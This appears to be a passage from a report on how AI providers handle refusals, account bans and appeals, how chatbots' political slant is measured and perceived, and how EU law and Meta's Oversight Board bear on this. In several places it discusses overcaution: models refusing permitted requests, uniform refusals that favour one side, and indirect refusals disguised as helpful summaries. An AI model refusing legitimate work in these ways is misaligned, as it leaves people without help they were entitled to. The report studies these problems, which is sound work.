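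The 75.4 per cent includes replies that offered sympathy or pointed to legal options without explaining how to break the rule. For a tenant facing an unlawful rule, a referral to a housing adviser could be more useful than advice on how to evade it, so some of the replies that Pattison and colleagues count as refusals may have been good advice.

There is also a case for declining such requests uniformly. The model has only the user's account and can't check it, and people often think the rules they want to break are unfair. In the study, the facts that made a rule unjust were true by design, but in real conversations a model that helped whenever a user described a rule as unjust would also help people who were mistaken or lying.

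Uniform refusal can still favour one side of a dispute. Suppose a landlord illegally bars families with children from a shared garden, and a model refuses every tenant who asks how to get round the ban. The model treats the tenants alike, but each refusal favours the landlord. The refusals meet Leventhal's consistency criterion for fair procedures but arguably fail his ethicality criterion. A matched-pair test that swapped one tenant for another would not detect this problem.

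## Appeals against refusals and account bans

If the tenant keeps rewording the request for a blockade flyer until the provider bans the account, they can usually appeal against the ban but have no comparable way to appeal against the refusals that led to it.

### What users can appeal

Anthropic lists three grounds for bans: repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of its terms of service. A banned user can appeal by logging in to the account and filling in a form, and the company's Safeguards team can then investigate. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review, and users who think a warning was a mistake can send an email.

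OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the company's enforcement actions, which include restricting accounts, issuing warnings, blocking search results and stopping people from sharing content. Users can challenge these actions by email or through customer support, and OpenAI has a separate form for deactivated accounts. There is little evidence about Google beyond one user's post, *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), about a suspended account on Antigravity, the company's coding tool. The user filled in an appeal form, expected the account back within 72 hours, and was still waiting after 90 hours.

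Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's appeal procedure mentions refusals. A refused user can press a feedback button, add context or try again. Adding context gives the user some voice, but the same model decides again and nobody checks whether the first refusal was a mistake. Trying again may put the account at risk. In its report on 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's policy violations and sends warnings, and said repeated misuse could lead to termination. A user who rewords a request because the refusal seems mistaken could look much like one trying to evade the rule.

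Cost is a plausible reason for the gap. In an invented example, a provider's models refuse ten million requests a day, users contest 1 per cent of the refusals, and each review takes two minutes. The provider would need more than 400 people reviewing for eight hours a day. A cheaper design would have a second model reconsider the request immediately, using the written rule and the user's explanation, while people checked a sample of its decisions. The tenant needs the flyer this week, so a quick review may be more useful to them than a careful one next month.

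### From notice to correction

An appeal has six steps: notice, reason, form, reviewer, reply and correction of the rule. Fair-process theory makes a prediction about each.

**Notice.** Users can't object to a penalty they don't know about. Researchers who surveyed Twitter's rule-breakers suspected that silence can also seem disrespectful. OpenAI says only that it "may notify" users of an action and the reasons for it. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Michael McConnell, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, recommends that companies tell users about a penalty when they impose it, name the rule and the options for appeal, and keep this information available after closing the account.

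A useful reason identifies the conduct as well as the rule. If the tenant is told the ban was for "four requests for help with blocking a public building", they can reply that two of the four were about a lawful rally, which they couldn't do if told only of "repeated violations of our usage policy". The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on a banned account, describes more than 750 public comments. Many came from people who said they had never received an explanation, or that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. These people chose to write in, so their comments don't show how common such cases are.

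The appeal form is the user's main chance to have a voice, so procedural justice theory favours a form with space for the user's own account over one with only tick boxes. OpenAI asks for any relevant context, but warns that misuse of the complaints process may lead to action against the user. This warning should discourage spam, but it could also deter honest users who are unsure of their case.

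*Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) summarises research finding that people see an appeal as less fair when the original decision-maker hears it than when someone new does. People also tend to prefer human reviewers. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that this is because people expect humans to be easier to influence. In their online study, the preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. This fits Thibaut and Walker's instrumental explanation, and it means the preference is not evidence that human reviewers make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's report on 2024 stated that a human agent reviewed appeals against account terminations.

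Inviting people to object raises their expectations. Someone who speaks up and sees no sign that it counted can feel worse treated than someone who was never asked. Psychologists call this the frustration effect. The students in the 1990 workload experiment placed some value on being heard even though they knew the decision was final. An appeal form, by contrast, implies that someone will reconsider, so a stock rejection is more likely to feel like a broken promise.

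Posts on OpenAI's user forum in June 2026 show how this can happen. In *Account Deactivated*, a support representative acknowledged that a known issue had led OpenAI to deactivate some accounts incorrectly. A user who believed the issue had affected them said they received an automated rejection of their appeal. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, another user described days of unanswered emails while other people banned at about the same time got their accounts back. Outsiders can't tell whether these two bans were mistakes, but a reply that addressed even one point from the user's appeal would show that someone had read it.

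**Correction of the rule.** If several tenants win appeals over rally flyers, the provider needs to fix the rule or the model, or the next tenant will have to appeal too. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for public reports on how challenges change both outcomes and rules. Anthropic publishes how many bans it reverses, but these figures don't show what else it changed as a result.

### Does a right of appeal make AI decisions seem fairer?

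In the most direct experiment, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 267 people read about a fictional process in which an algorithm decided on loan applications. The descriptions varied in whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. Some participants read about a loan for a holiday and others about a loan for a home.

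The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. Neither human oversight nor the size of the stakes had a detectable effect on either perception. In exploratory analyses, oversight may have made the process seem less consistent and more biased. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that Facebook users saw algorithms as impartial.

Even when the process included an appeal, participants could still rate it poorly for voice and for influence over the outcome. They had apparently noticed that an appeal comes after the decision and may not change it. A provider that adds an appeal form can therefore expect users to see the process as easier to correct, but not necessarily to feel heard.

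Other results are mixed. Yurrita and colleagues cite an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues that tested several appeal designs and found that none improved perceptions of fairness. *Fair and Responsible AI* cites one by Lee and colleagues, who found that people dividing things within a group thought the result was fairer if they could correct or appeal an algorithm's decision. Those people had real control over the outcome, whereas a banned user can only ask the provider to reconsider. None of these experiments involved a refusal or a ban by an AI provider, and none measured whether people followed the rules afterwards.

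### What Anthropic's figures can and cannot show

Anthropic has published figures on bans and appeals for four half-years. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
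| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at spotting them or more generous. The mix of bans may also have changed.

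The stated grounds for bans widened before the jump between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy, as it did for the first half of 2025. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) added its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Anthropic gave the same grounds for the first half of 2026, so the new wording can't by itself explain the jump, but it does make comparisons with the first two periods unreliable. A wider range of grounds could also affect the overturn rate, since a user may find it easier to prove where they live than what they meant by a request. Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by ground.

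**An overturn rate is not an error rate.** It covers only the people who appealed, and it depends on the reviewers being right. The 42,000 successful appeals amount to 0.4 per cent of all bans in the first half of 2026, but the true share of mistaken bans could be far higher. If reviewers never reinstate an account that deserved its ban, the number of mistaken bans is:

mistaken bans = successful appeals ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

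Neither share is known. With invented values, the same 42,000 successful appeals could mean any of these totals:

| | Reviewers catch every mistake | Reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|
| Half of wrongly banned users appeal | 84,000 (0.7% of bans) | 168,000 (1.5%) |
| One in 20 appeals | 840,000 (7.4%) | 1.68 million (14.7%) |

All four totals are compatible with an overturn rate of 10.6 per cent. If people created many of the accounts in bulk for spam or fraud, they probably wouldn't appeal, and the true error rate could be near the low end. But honest users may also skip the appeal and open an account elsewhere. Some appeals in each half-year will concern bans from the previous one, so even the published rates are approximate.

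The rate also leaves out mistakes that a company corrects outside the appeals process. If OpenAI restored wrongly deactivated accounts in bulk in June 2026, those corrections might not be counted as successful appeals. If a user's appeal had failed before the restoration, the ban could even be counted as correctly upheld.

A low overturn rate may therefore mean that a provider bans carefully, or that its reviewers don't look closely. To estimate the error rate, a provider could re-examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, using reviewers who don't know the original reason for each ban. If 2 per cent of 1,000 sampled bans were mistaken, the margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points. Reviewing 1,000 bans would be a small task for a company that handled 398,000 appeals in six months.

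### The right to object in European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes parts of this process compulsory for some online services, through three main duties:

- **A statement of reasons.** A service that hosts users' content must explain its decision when it restricts that content or suspends an account because of it.
- **An internal complaint.** An online platform, meaning a host that also spreads users' content to the public, must let them challenge such decisions free of charge. It can't leave the answer entirely to software.
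- **Out-of-court settlement.** Users can take the dispute to an independent certified body. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, this covers removed posts, lost advertising income, suspended accounts and decisions to leave reported content online.

These duties fit AI models awkwardly, because a refusal doesn't remove anything the user has published. They apply more naturally to features that resemble a platform, such as OpenAI's store of custom chatbots. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its Claude.ai service, and treats the training that makes Claude decline harmful requests as outside the law's scope. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the ChatGPT chat interface as a covered service,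 but promises a complaint procedure only for "certain moderation decisions". OpenAI's report on the previous year counted account terminations for content violations in ChatGPT. The tenant in an EU country therefore seems to have a better legal case against the ban than against the refusal.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a first for an AI chatbot according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, about 185.6 million people a month in the EU used its search function in the six months to September. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the designation brings risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for researchers from January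 2027. They consider it unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. The duties on internal complaints and out-of-court disputes don't apply to search engines as such, so the designation alone won't give users whose requests are refused a right of appeal. It could still help them indirectly if researchers use this data to study mistaken refusals.

### Results under the Digital Services Act

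The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and that platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99 per cent of all moderation decisions under their own terms rather than in response to reports of illegal content. Most of these disputes are therefore about private rules, as disputes with AI providers would be.

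Reversal rates differ widely between companies. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard uses official data for the second half of 2025 to calculate an overall rate of 39 per cent, with 9.6 per cent at YouTube, 46 per cent at TikTok and 93.5 per cent at the online retailer SHEIN. Anthropic's 10.6 per cent is close to YouTube's rate, but this is little evidence of which company is more accurate, because the platforms' totals mix accounts with posts, videos and product listings, and services define complaints differently.

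The law also lets platforms stop handling complaints from people who repeatedly file clearly unfounded ones. YouTube reported about 1.5 million such suspensions and 7 million complaints in the half-year. If many of these users had a genuine grievance but didn't know how to argue it, the rule would shut out some of the people the complaint procedure should help.

Out-of-court disputes look like a triumph for users at first sight. Maynard found that 85.5 per cent of the 7,770 decisions in the half-year went against the platform, and suggested that stronger cases might be reaching this stage, or that platforms' own reviews might be too lenient. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) points to a simpler explanation. The centre, one of the certified bodies, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026:

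| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned by default, because the platform didn't send the content | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88 per cent of these cases if defaults are counted, and 59 per cent of those where the centre could examine the content. Defaults probably account for much of Maynard's figure too, although it covers other bodies and a slightly different period.

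Users challenging account suspensions fared worst. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but had enough material to review fewer than 150, of which it overturned 35 per cent. Nearly everyone else could expect a default decision in their favour, but the centre's decisions aren't binding, so platforms can ignore them. The centre reports weekly messages from frustrated users who had formally won but still had no account, whereas outcome favourability alone would predict that winners are satisfied. The centre took an average of 65 days to reach a decision.

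An outside body reviewing a ban by an AI provider would face a similar problem with evidence. It would need the conversations behind the ban, which are usually private and may describe other people. The tenant could consent to sharing them, but the provider would still have to hand over the relevant messages and say which rule they broke.

### Meta's Oversight Board as an appeal body

Meta's Oversight Board hears a small number of cases in depth, publishes its reasoning, and can issue binding decisions on individual posts. But as of December 2026, users can't appeal to it over a disabled account, and only Meta can refer such cases.

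The first led to the June 2026 decision on an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. The account had posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with Meta's decision to disable the account permanently but criticised the procedure. Meta told users on one page that a 30-day restriction could follow five strikes, and on another that the threshold was ten. Instagram also had no temporary suspension between blocking live broadcasts and closing the account permanently. The journalist got the threats reviewed only because she knew people at Meta.

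The Board's five principles for account bans include detailed reasons, disclosure of any role automation or governments played, and appeals in which users can explain themselves in writing. All of these would suit an AI provider. The Board decided its leading case on fair procedure without hearing from the person Meta had banned, who made no statement.

A second case, announced in the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), concerns an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture. Meta referred this case too, and the user hadn't appealed against the ban. Both cases raise hard questions about how to punish abusive accounts, but neither resembles the main complaint in the public comments, which came from people who said they had done nothing wrong. A company that chooses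 which bans an outside body reviews can keep that body from seeing its least defensible ones, even unintentionally.

The Board has been more useful for correcting rules than for helping individuals. Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*), and Social Media Today reports that the company has implemented about 75 per cent. One change made Meta's notices more specific when it removes posts after government reports. But Meta disables billions of accounts a year, according to McConnell, so even a much larger board could hear only a tiny fraction of the disputes.

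An AI provider could copy the Board's strengths by letting an outside panel choose a few cases from all the appeals the provider receives, including failed appeals against refusals if the provider accepted them. The provider then couldn't limit the panel to bans that were easy to defend. The panel would need access to the conversations and the provider's internal rules, and it could order the provider to fix a mistaken rule for everyone. The provider's own reviewers would handle the ordinary cases.

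## Perceived political bias

A tenant who loses an appeal may conclude that the provider sides with landlords. Rent is a political subject, and a suspicion of political bias does more damage than one odd refusal, because it leads people to expect that later decisions will go the same way. Three things could lie behind it:

- slant in answers, if the model describes rent control mainly through the landlords' arguments
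- unequal refusals, if the model writes the landlords' flyer but declines the tenants' equivalent, much as some models helped to criticise certain governments and not others
- perceived slant, if readers see a political lean in the answers, whether or not a careful test would find one

Perceived and actual political bias need not occur together. A reader can see slant in a balanced answer, and a model can refuse one side more often without anyone noticing. A provider can directly change what its model answers and refuses, but not how people perceive it.

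### What readers see

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published the largest study of perceived slant in 2025. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed Americans the answers without naming the models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 people compared answers head to head and made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each.

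According to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), readers saw the responses of nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. Readers saw Google's models as closest to neutral and OpenAI's as having four times as much slant as Google's. One answer they saw as left-leaning, from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, argued for abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence.

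Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The answers then used more ambivalent language, and readers saw less slant and rated the quality higher. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. This is useful to providers because a short instruction was enough to change how people saw the answers. However, the study didn't measure whether people accept a model's refusals, which is different from wanting to use it.

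*AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) reports similar results from a later round of ratings, which covered models released by late summer 2025. Readers rated all the major models except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning. They placed Grok furthest to the left, although its owner, Elon Musk, campaigns against "woke" AI. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to unslanted answers. This suggests people don't simply want a model that agrees with them, although readers who like an answer may be more inclined to call it fair.

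Perceived slant does not measure error. Most of the questions are about values, so there is no correct answer to compare responses with. Hall acknowledges that even when a question has a correct answer, that answer may still look slanted.

### The same questions in 2026

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reused the perception study's questions to test newer models for the *Washington Post*. A reporter, rather than a sample of the public, classified the answers, so the test did not repeat the perception study. The models also had to answer in no more than 30 words.

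OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments on 24 of the 30 questions (80 per cent) and only right-leaning arguments on one. Gemini presented both sides more than 90 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 per cent of its answers and both sides in 57 per cent.

A critic then reran the test on two of the models and changed the conditions one at a time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports these shares of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

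| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Rerun with none of the *Post*'s instructions | 34% | 9% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Most Republicans would reject the answer that the *Post* counted as right-leaning, so a model's rejection of it isn't evidence of left-wing bias. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30 per cent of each party favoured the answer associated with that party.

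The rerun shows that the 80 per cent figure depends heavily on the set-up, but it doesn't rule out bias in GPT-5.5, because a reply can mention both sides and still firmly favour one. Under stricter scoring of the same final set of answers, 73 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 30 per cent of Claude's. Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, did most of this scoring.

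The criticism may also apply to the original study. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used the same instructions, including one not to give "the essay" a title, but with a longer word limit. The critic suspects that the word "essay" prompts a model to argue for one side, though the differences in the experiment testing this were within the margin of error. If the critic is right, readers in the 2025 study saw more slant than they would in ordinary conversations.

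Results differ even more between kinds of test. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. Arya, which the right-wing site Gab built to be conservative, gave conservative answers to almost every question, but in the *Post*'s test it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok moved to the right on one of the Brookings quizzes, but the other classified it as an "establishment liberal".

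Tests that force a model to choose produce the most dramatic results. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The choices reveal a lean, but they don't show how often either model would express it unprompted.

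Whether an answer seems politically biased also depends on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote about 107 issues in Swedish politics. The models were usually near the middle of the Swedish parties, except Grok, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. An answer that looks left-wing in Texas may look moderate in Stockholm, so a provider that offers the same model worldwide can't be in the centre everywhere.

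### How an even rule produces uneven refusals

Suppose a provider prohibits flyers that call for blocking a building, and its model applies the rule the same way to everyone. It refuses 90 per cent of requests that break the rule and mistakenly refuses 1 per cent of those that don't. Tenants and landlords each make 1,000 requests for flyers, but tenants ask for a blockade more often, perhaps because landlords can use lawyers instead.

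| | Tenants | Landlords |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that break the rule | 100 | 20 |
| Correct refusals | 90 | 18 |
| Mistaken refusals | 9 | about 10 |
| All refusals | 99 | about 28 |
| Mistakes as a share of refusals | 9% | 35% |

The model refuses tenants about three and a half times as often as landlords, although a matched-pair test would find no difference in how it treats them. Tenants can accurately complain that they get most of the refusals, and landlords that their refusals are far more likely to be mistakes, but neither fact shows that the model is biased.

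A 2024 study by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues found that Twitter had suspended supporters of Donald Trump much more often than supporters of Joe Biden around the 2020 election. But the Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when groups of only Republicans judged the quality. The researchers concluded that a politically neutral policy would still produce unequal sanctions. The difference in suspensions is therefore not enough to show that Twitter was biased, though the study doesn't prove that it enforced its rules neutrally.

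Asking Republicans to judge the news sites was important because a biased definition of misinformation could have produced the same figures. A provider could similarly ask people from each side of a dispute to classify a sample of refused requests under the written rule. If tenants and landlords largely agree on which flyers call for a blockade, the unequal refusal totals probably reflect what people asked for. If they disagree, the wording of the rule may favour one side.

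A rule can also be unfair in what it targets. This provider prohibits blockades, which tenants use, but has no rule against drafting harsh eviction notices, which landlords use. Applying the blockade rule evenly doesn't correct this imbalance, which a tenant could reasonably see as the real bias.

### Why both sides can feel wronged

In 1985 the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television reports about a massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the reports favoured the other side. Researchers call this the hostile media effect. One explanation is that people who are sure the facts support them see equal treatment as a distortion. Similarly, a tenant and a landlord could read the same answer about rent control and each feel that the model had taken the other's side.

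The hostile media effect can explain only part of what Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found. It fits the stronger slant that Republicans saw, but if it were the only cause, Democrats should have seen the models as leaning right. Many of them saw a lean towards their own side instead. The effect can't explain why people say that a model favours them, so agreement between the parties is better evidence of slant than complaints from one of them.

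People can also come to perceive bias because others tell them about it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of telling people that a model is biased. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each discussed one of their economic beliefs with ChatGPT in three rounds. These beliefs conflicted with the consensus among academic economists, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to persuade the participants without making up evidence.

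Before the conversation, participants were randomly split into four equal groups. The first read nothing, and the second read a general warning that AI can be biased. The third and fourth read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth group's warning also mentioned the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

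Without a warning, the conversation reduced people's agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger partisan warning, it reduced agreement by 0.86 points, so the warning cut the persuasive effect by 28 per cent (95 per cent interval from 16 to 40). The share of people who completely abandoned the belief fell from 34 to 22 per cent. The difference in effect between Democrats and Republicans was not statistically significant.

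The warnings contained only true information. Republicans read about Altman's donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about a $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund. A critic can therefore make a provider look partisan to either audience without lying. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more in the conversation.

**This experiment measured persuasion, not acceptance of rules.** Someone can reject a model's argument about tax cuts and still agree that its provider may prohibit blockade flyers. The result is more relevant to the reasons given in refusals, since these are also meant to persuade. A tenant who thinks the provider favours landlords may dismiss a sensible explanation and argue with it, as these participants did. Researchers could test whether the warnings also affect acceptance of rules by giving them before a policy refusal and asking whether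 the provider has the right to make the rule.

The general warning had no detectable effect on persuasion, so a provider can probably admit that its model may be biased without making its explanations less convincing. This may not hold when users suspect bias against them in particular.

### When people care more about the result

Linda Skitka found that people with a strong moral conviction attend less to process, a finding especially relevant to political requests. She argues that people rely on the fairness of a process when they aren't sure what the right decision is, and that a conviction removes that uncertainty.

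Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen tested this in 2002 with the case of Elián González, a Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami fought to keep him in the United States. They surveyed Americans before federal agents seized the boy, after the raid, and after his return to Cuba. The strength of people's moral convictions predicted whether they accepted the outcome, but how fair they had thought the process before the raid did not. This is stronger than most survey evidence because people first gave their opinions of the process before they knew how the case would end.

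Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler re-examined the evidence in 2008 and disputed the conclusion. They argued that fair procedures still made people with strong moral convictions more willing to accept decisions. Skitka and Mullen replied that people's ratings of a procedure can change once they know its result. Someone outraged that the boy went back to Cuba may call the process unfair for that reason. In that case, ratings collected afterwards will predict acceptance even if the process had no influence.

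Researchers disagree about whether moral conviction removes the effect of fair process or only weakens it. Either would be a problem for a provider, because a refusal to help with a flyer about rent, abortion or immigration is more likely to involve a user's moral convictions than a refusal to reproduce song lyrics. Courtesy and reasons may therefore achieve less in political refusals than evidence from ordinary ones suggests. Conviction can also help the provider, since someone who thinks blockades are wrong will probably accept a refusal to help with one, however badly the model words it.

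A trial of fairer refusal messages could test whether their effect depends on how strong users' moral convictions are. Before any refusal, researchers could ask users how far their views on a set of topics reflect their core moral beliefs. If the fairer messages work only for people with weak convictions, they will probably do little in the political disputes that attract the most attention.

### How providers test themselves

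Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests of political bias, but they define neutrality differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Test material | 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics | About 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five political wordings |
| A neutral model | Gives both sides equally helpful, detailed and well-supported answers | Stays objective however slanted or emotional the question is |
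| Treatment of refusals | A separate score | One of five forms of bias |
| Grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking |

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which a model might have to argue for Democratic healthcare policy in one request and for Republican policy in another. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, compared with 97 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Opus 4.1 refused 5 per cent of the requests and Llama 4 refused 9 per cent.

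Newer Claude models have similar scores. *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* gives 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the safety report on a model from June 2026, describes the model's performance on bias as similar to that of earlier models.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing political questions without a valid reason. GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Political refusals were rare. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

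OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 500 were political, for example, the estimate would allow bias in up to 5 per cent of political responses.

A model can score high on such tests and still have a slant that readers can see. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent on Anthropic's test in the same year that the public rated Grok the most left-leaning major model. It may have argued equally well for both sides on request but taken left-leaning positions when someone simply asked a question. Anthropic's single percentage also doesn't show which side the failures disadvantaged. If a model scored 95 per cent and all its failures disadvantaged conservatives, they would have good reason to complain.

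Another weakness is that the companies use their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of the even-handedness ratings. Human graders agreed only 85 per cent of the time in a similar exercise. But models can agree because they share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested three AI judges on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), and they gave a deliberately balanced reply an average score of 15.5. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. A model trained until judges like these scored it at zero might therefore lean right.

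Graders can also fail to recognize an indirect refusal. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. For example, if landlords get the persuasive flyer they asked for but tenants who ask for one get a polite summary of housing policy, the tenants have effectively been refused.

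Hall argues that self-grading would not win public trust even if the grades were accurate, and wants companies to use ratings from the public. Hall is a paid adviser to Meta on other matters. Brookings calls for a shared standard that outsiders can test and criticises both OpenAI and Anthropic for a lack of transparency. The criticism fits OpenAI better, since Anthropic has published its prompts and its instructions to the graders.

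### Whether a model can be neutral at all

Anyone who sets a standard for neutrality has to define it. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* that no model can be fully neutral. A moderate position is still a position, silence tends to help whoever is already stronger, and even a commitment to hear all sides favours values such as tolerance. Neutrality is also technically difficult because training data and human ratings contain political biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer in a particular case.

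They conclude that developers should try to approximate neutrality, and propose eight ways of doing so. Four apply to a single answer. If someone asks whether a city should cap rents, the model could respond in any of these ways:

| Approach | Possible answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | It declines to discuss the question | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance | It says how many residents rent their homes | The answer may seem evasive, or hint at a view |
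| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out the main arguments on each side | Someone must decide which arguments are reasonable |
| Transparency | It gives an opinion and labels its political lean | The answer is still slanted |

Pluralism can produce false balance in practice. In the *Post*'s test, Gemini presented both sides even on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Readers may find such answers neutral, so a provider that relied only on public ratings could reward false balance.

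Other approaches apply to a whole system or to the market. A model could give every user much the same answer, whatever information it has about them, or adapt its politics to each user. Companies could also offer models with different political leanings. Hall sees some appeal in letting people choose among such models because no company would then dictate values to everyone, but worries that people would hear only what they already believe. This choice would also make neutrality harder to check, since two users who got different answers couldn't tell whether their models had different politics or one of them had received worse treatment.

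The argument that neutrality is impossible is convincing for the content of answers, but it doesn't excuse unequal treatment. Fisher and colleagues themselves treat neutrality as a matter of degree, and a model that writes flyers for both landlords and tenants is closer to neutral than one that writes them only for landlords. Applying a rule evenly is also less demanding than having no political values. A referee can enforce the offside rule equally against both teams without showing that it is the best rule.

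It is hard to decide which cases are alike. A landlords' group might say a tenants' blockade should be compared with a landlords' blockade. Tenants might compare it with a landlord changing the locks on someone who is behind on rent, because that is how a landlord would keep people out of a building. The provider has to choose one comparison, and its choice will be easier to defend if it publishes the test cases before either side asks the AI for a flyer.

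## Enforcing the law against AI firms

The AI companies that set rules for the tenant must also follow rules. Like the tenant, a company that dislikes a rule can comply, argue, look for a way around it or take its business elsewhere. Research on nursing homes, farmers and taxpayers gives some reason to think that fair treatment makes compliance more likely, but no study found so far tests this on AI companies. Recent enforcement cases show how authorities have treated these companies, but not how they would have responded to different treatment.

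### From persuasion to sanctions

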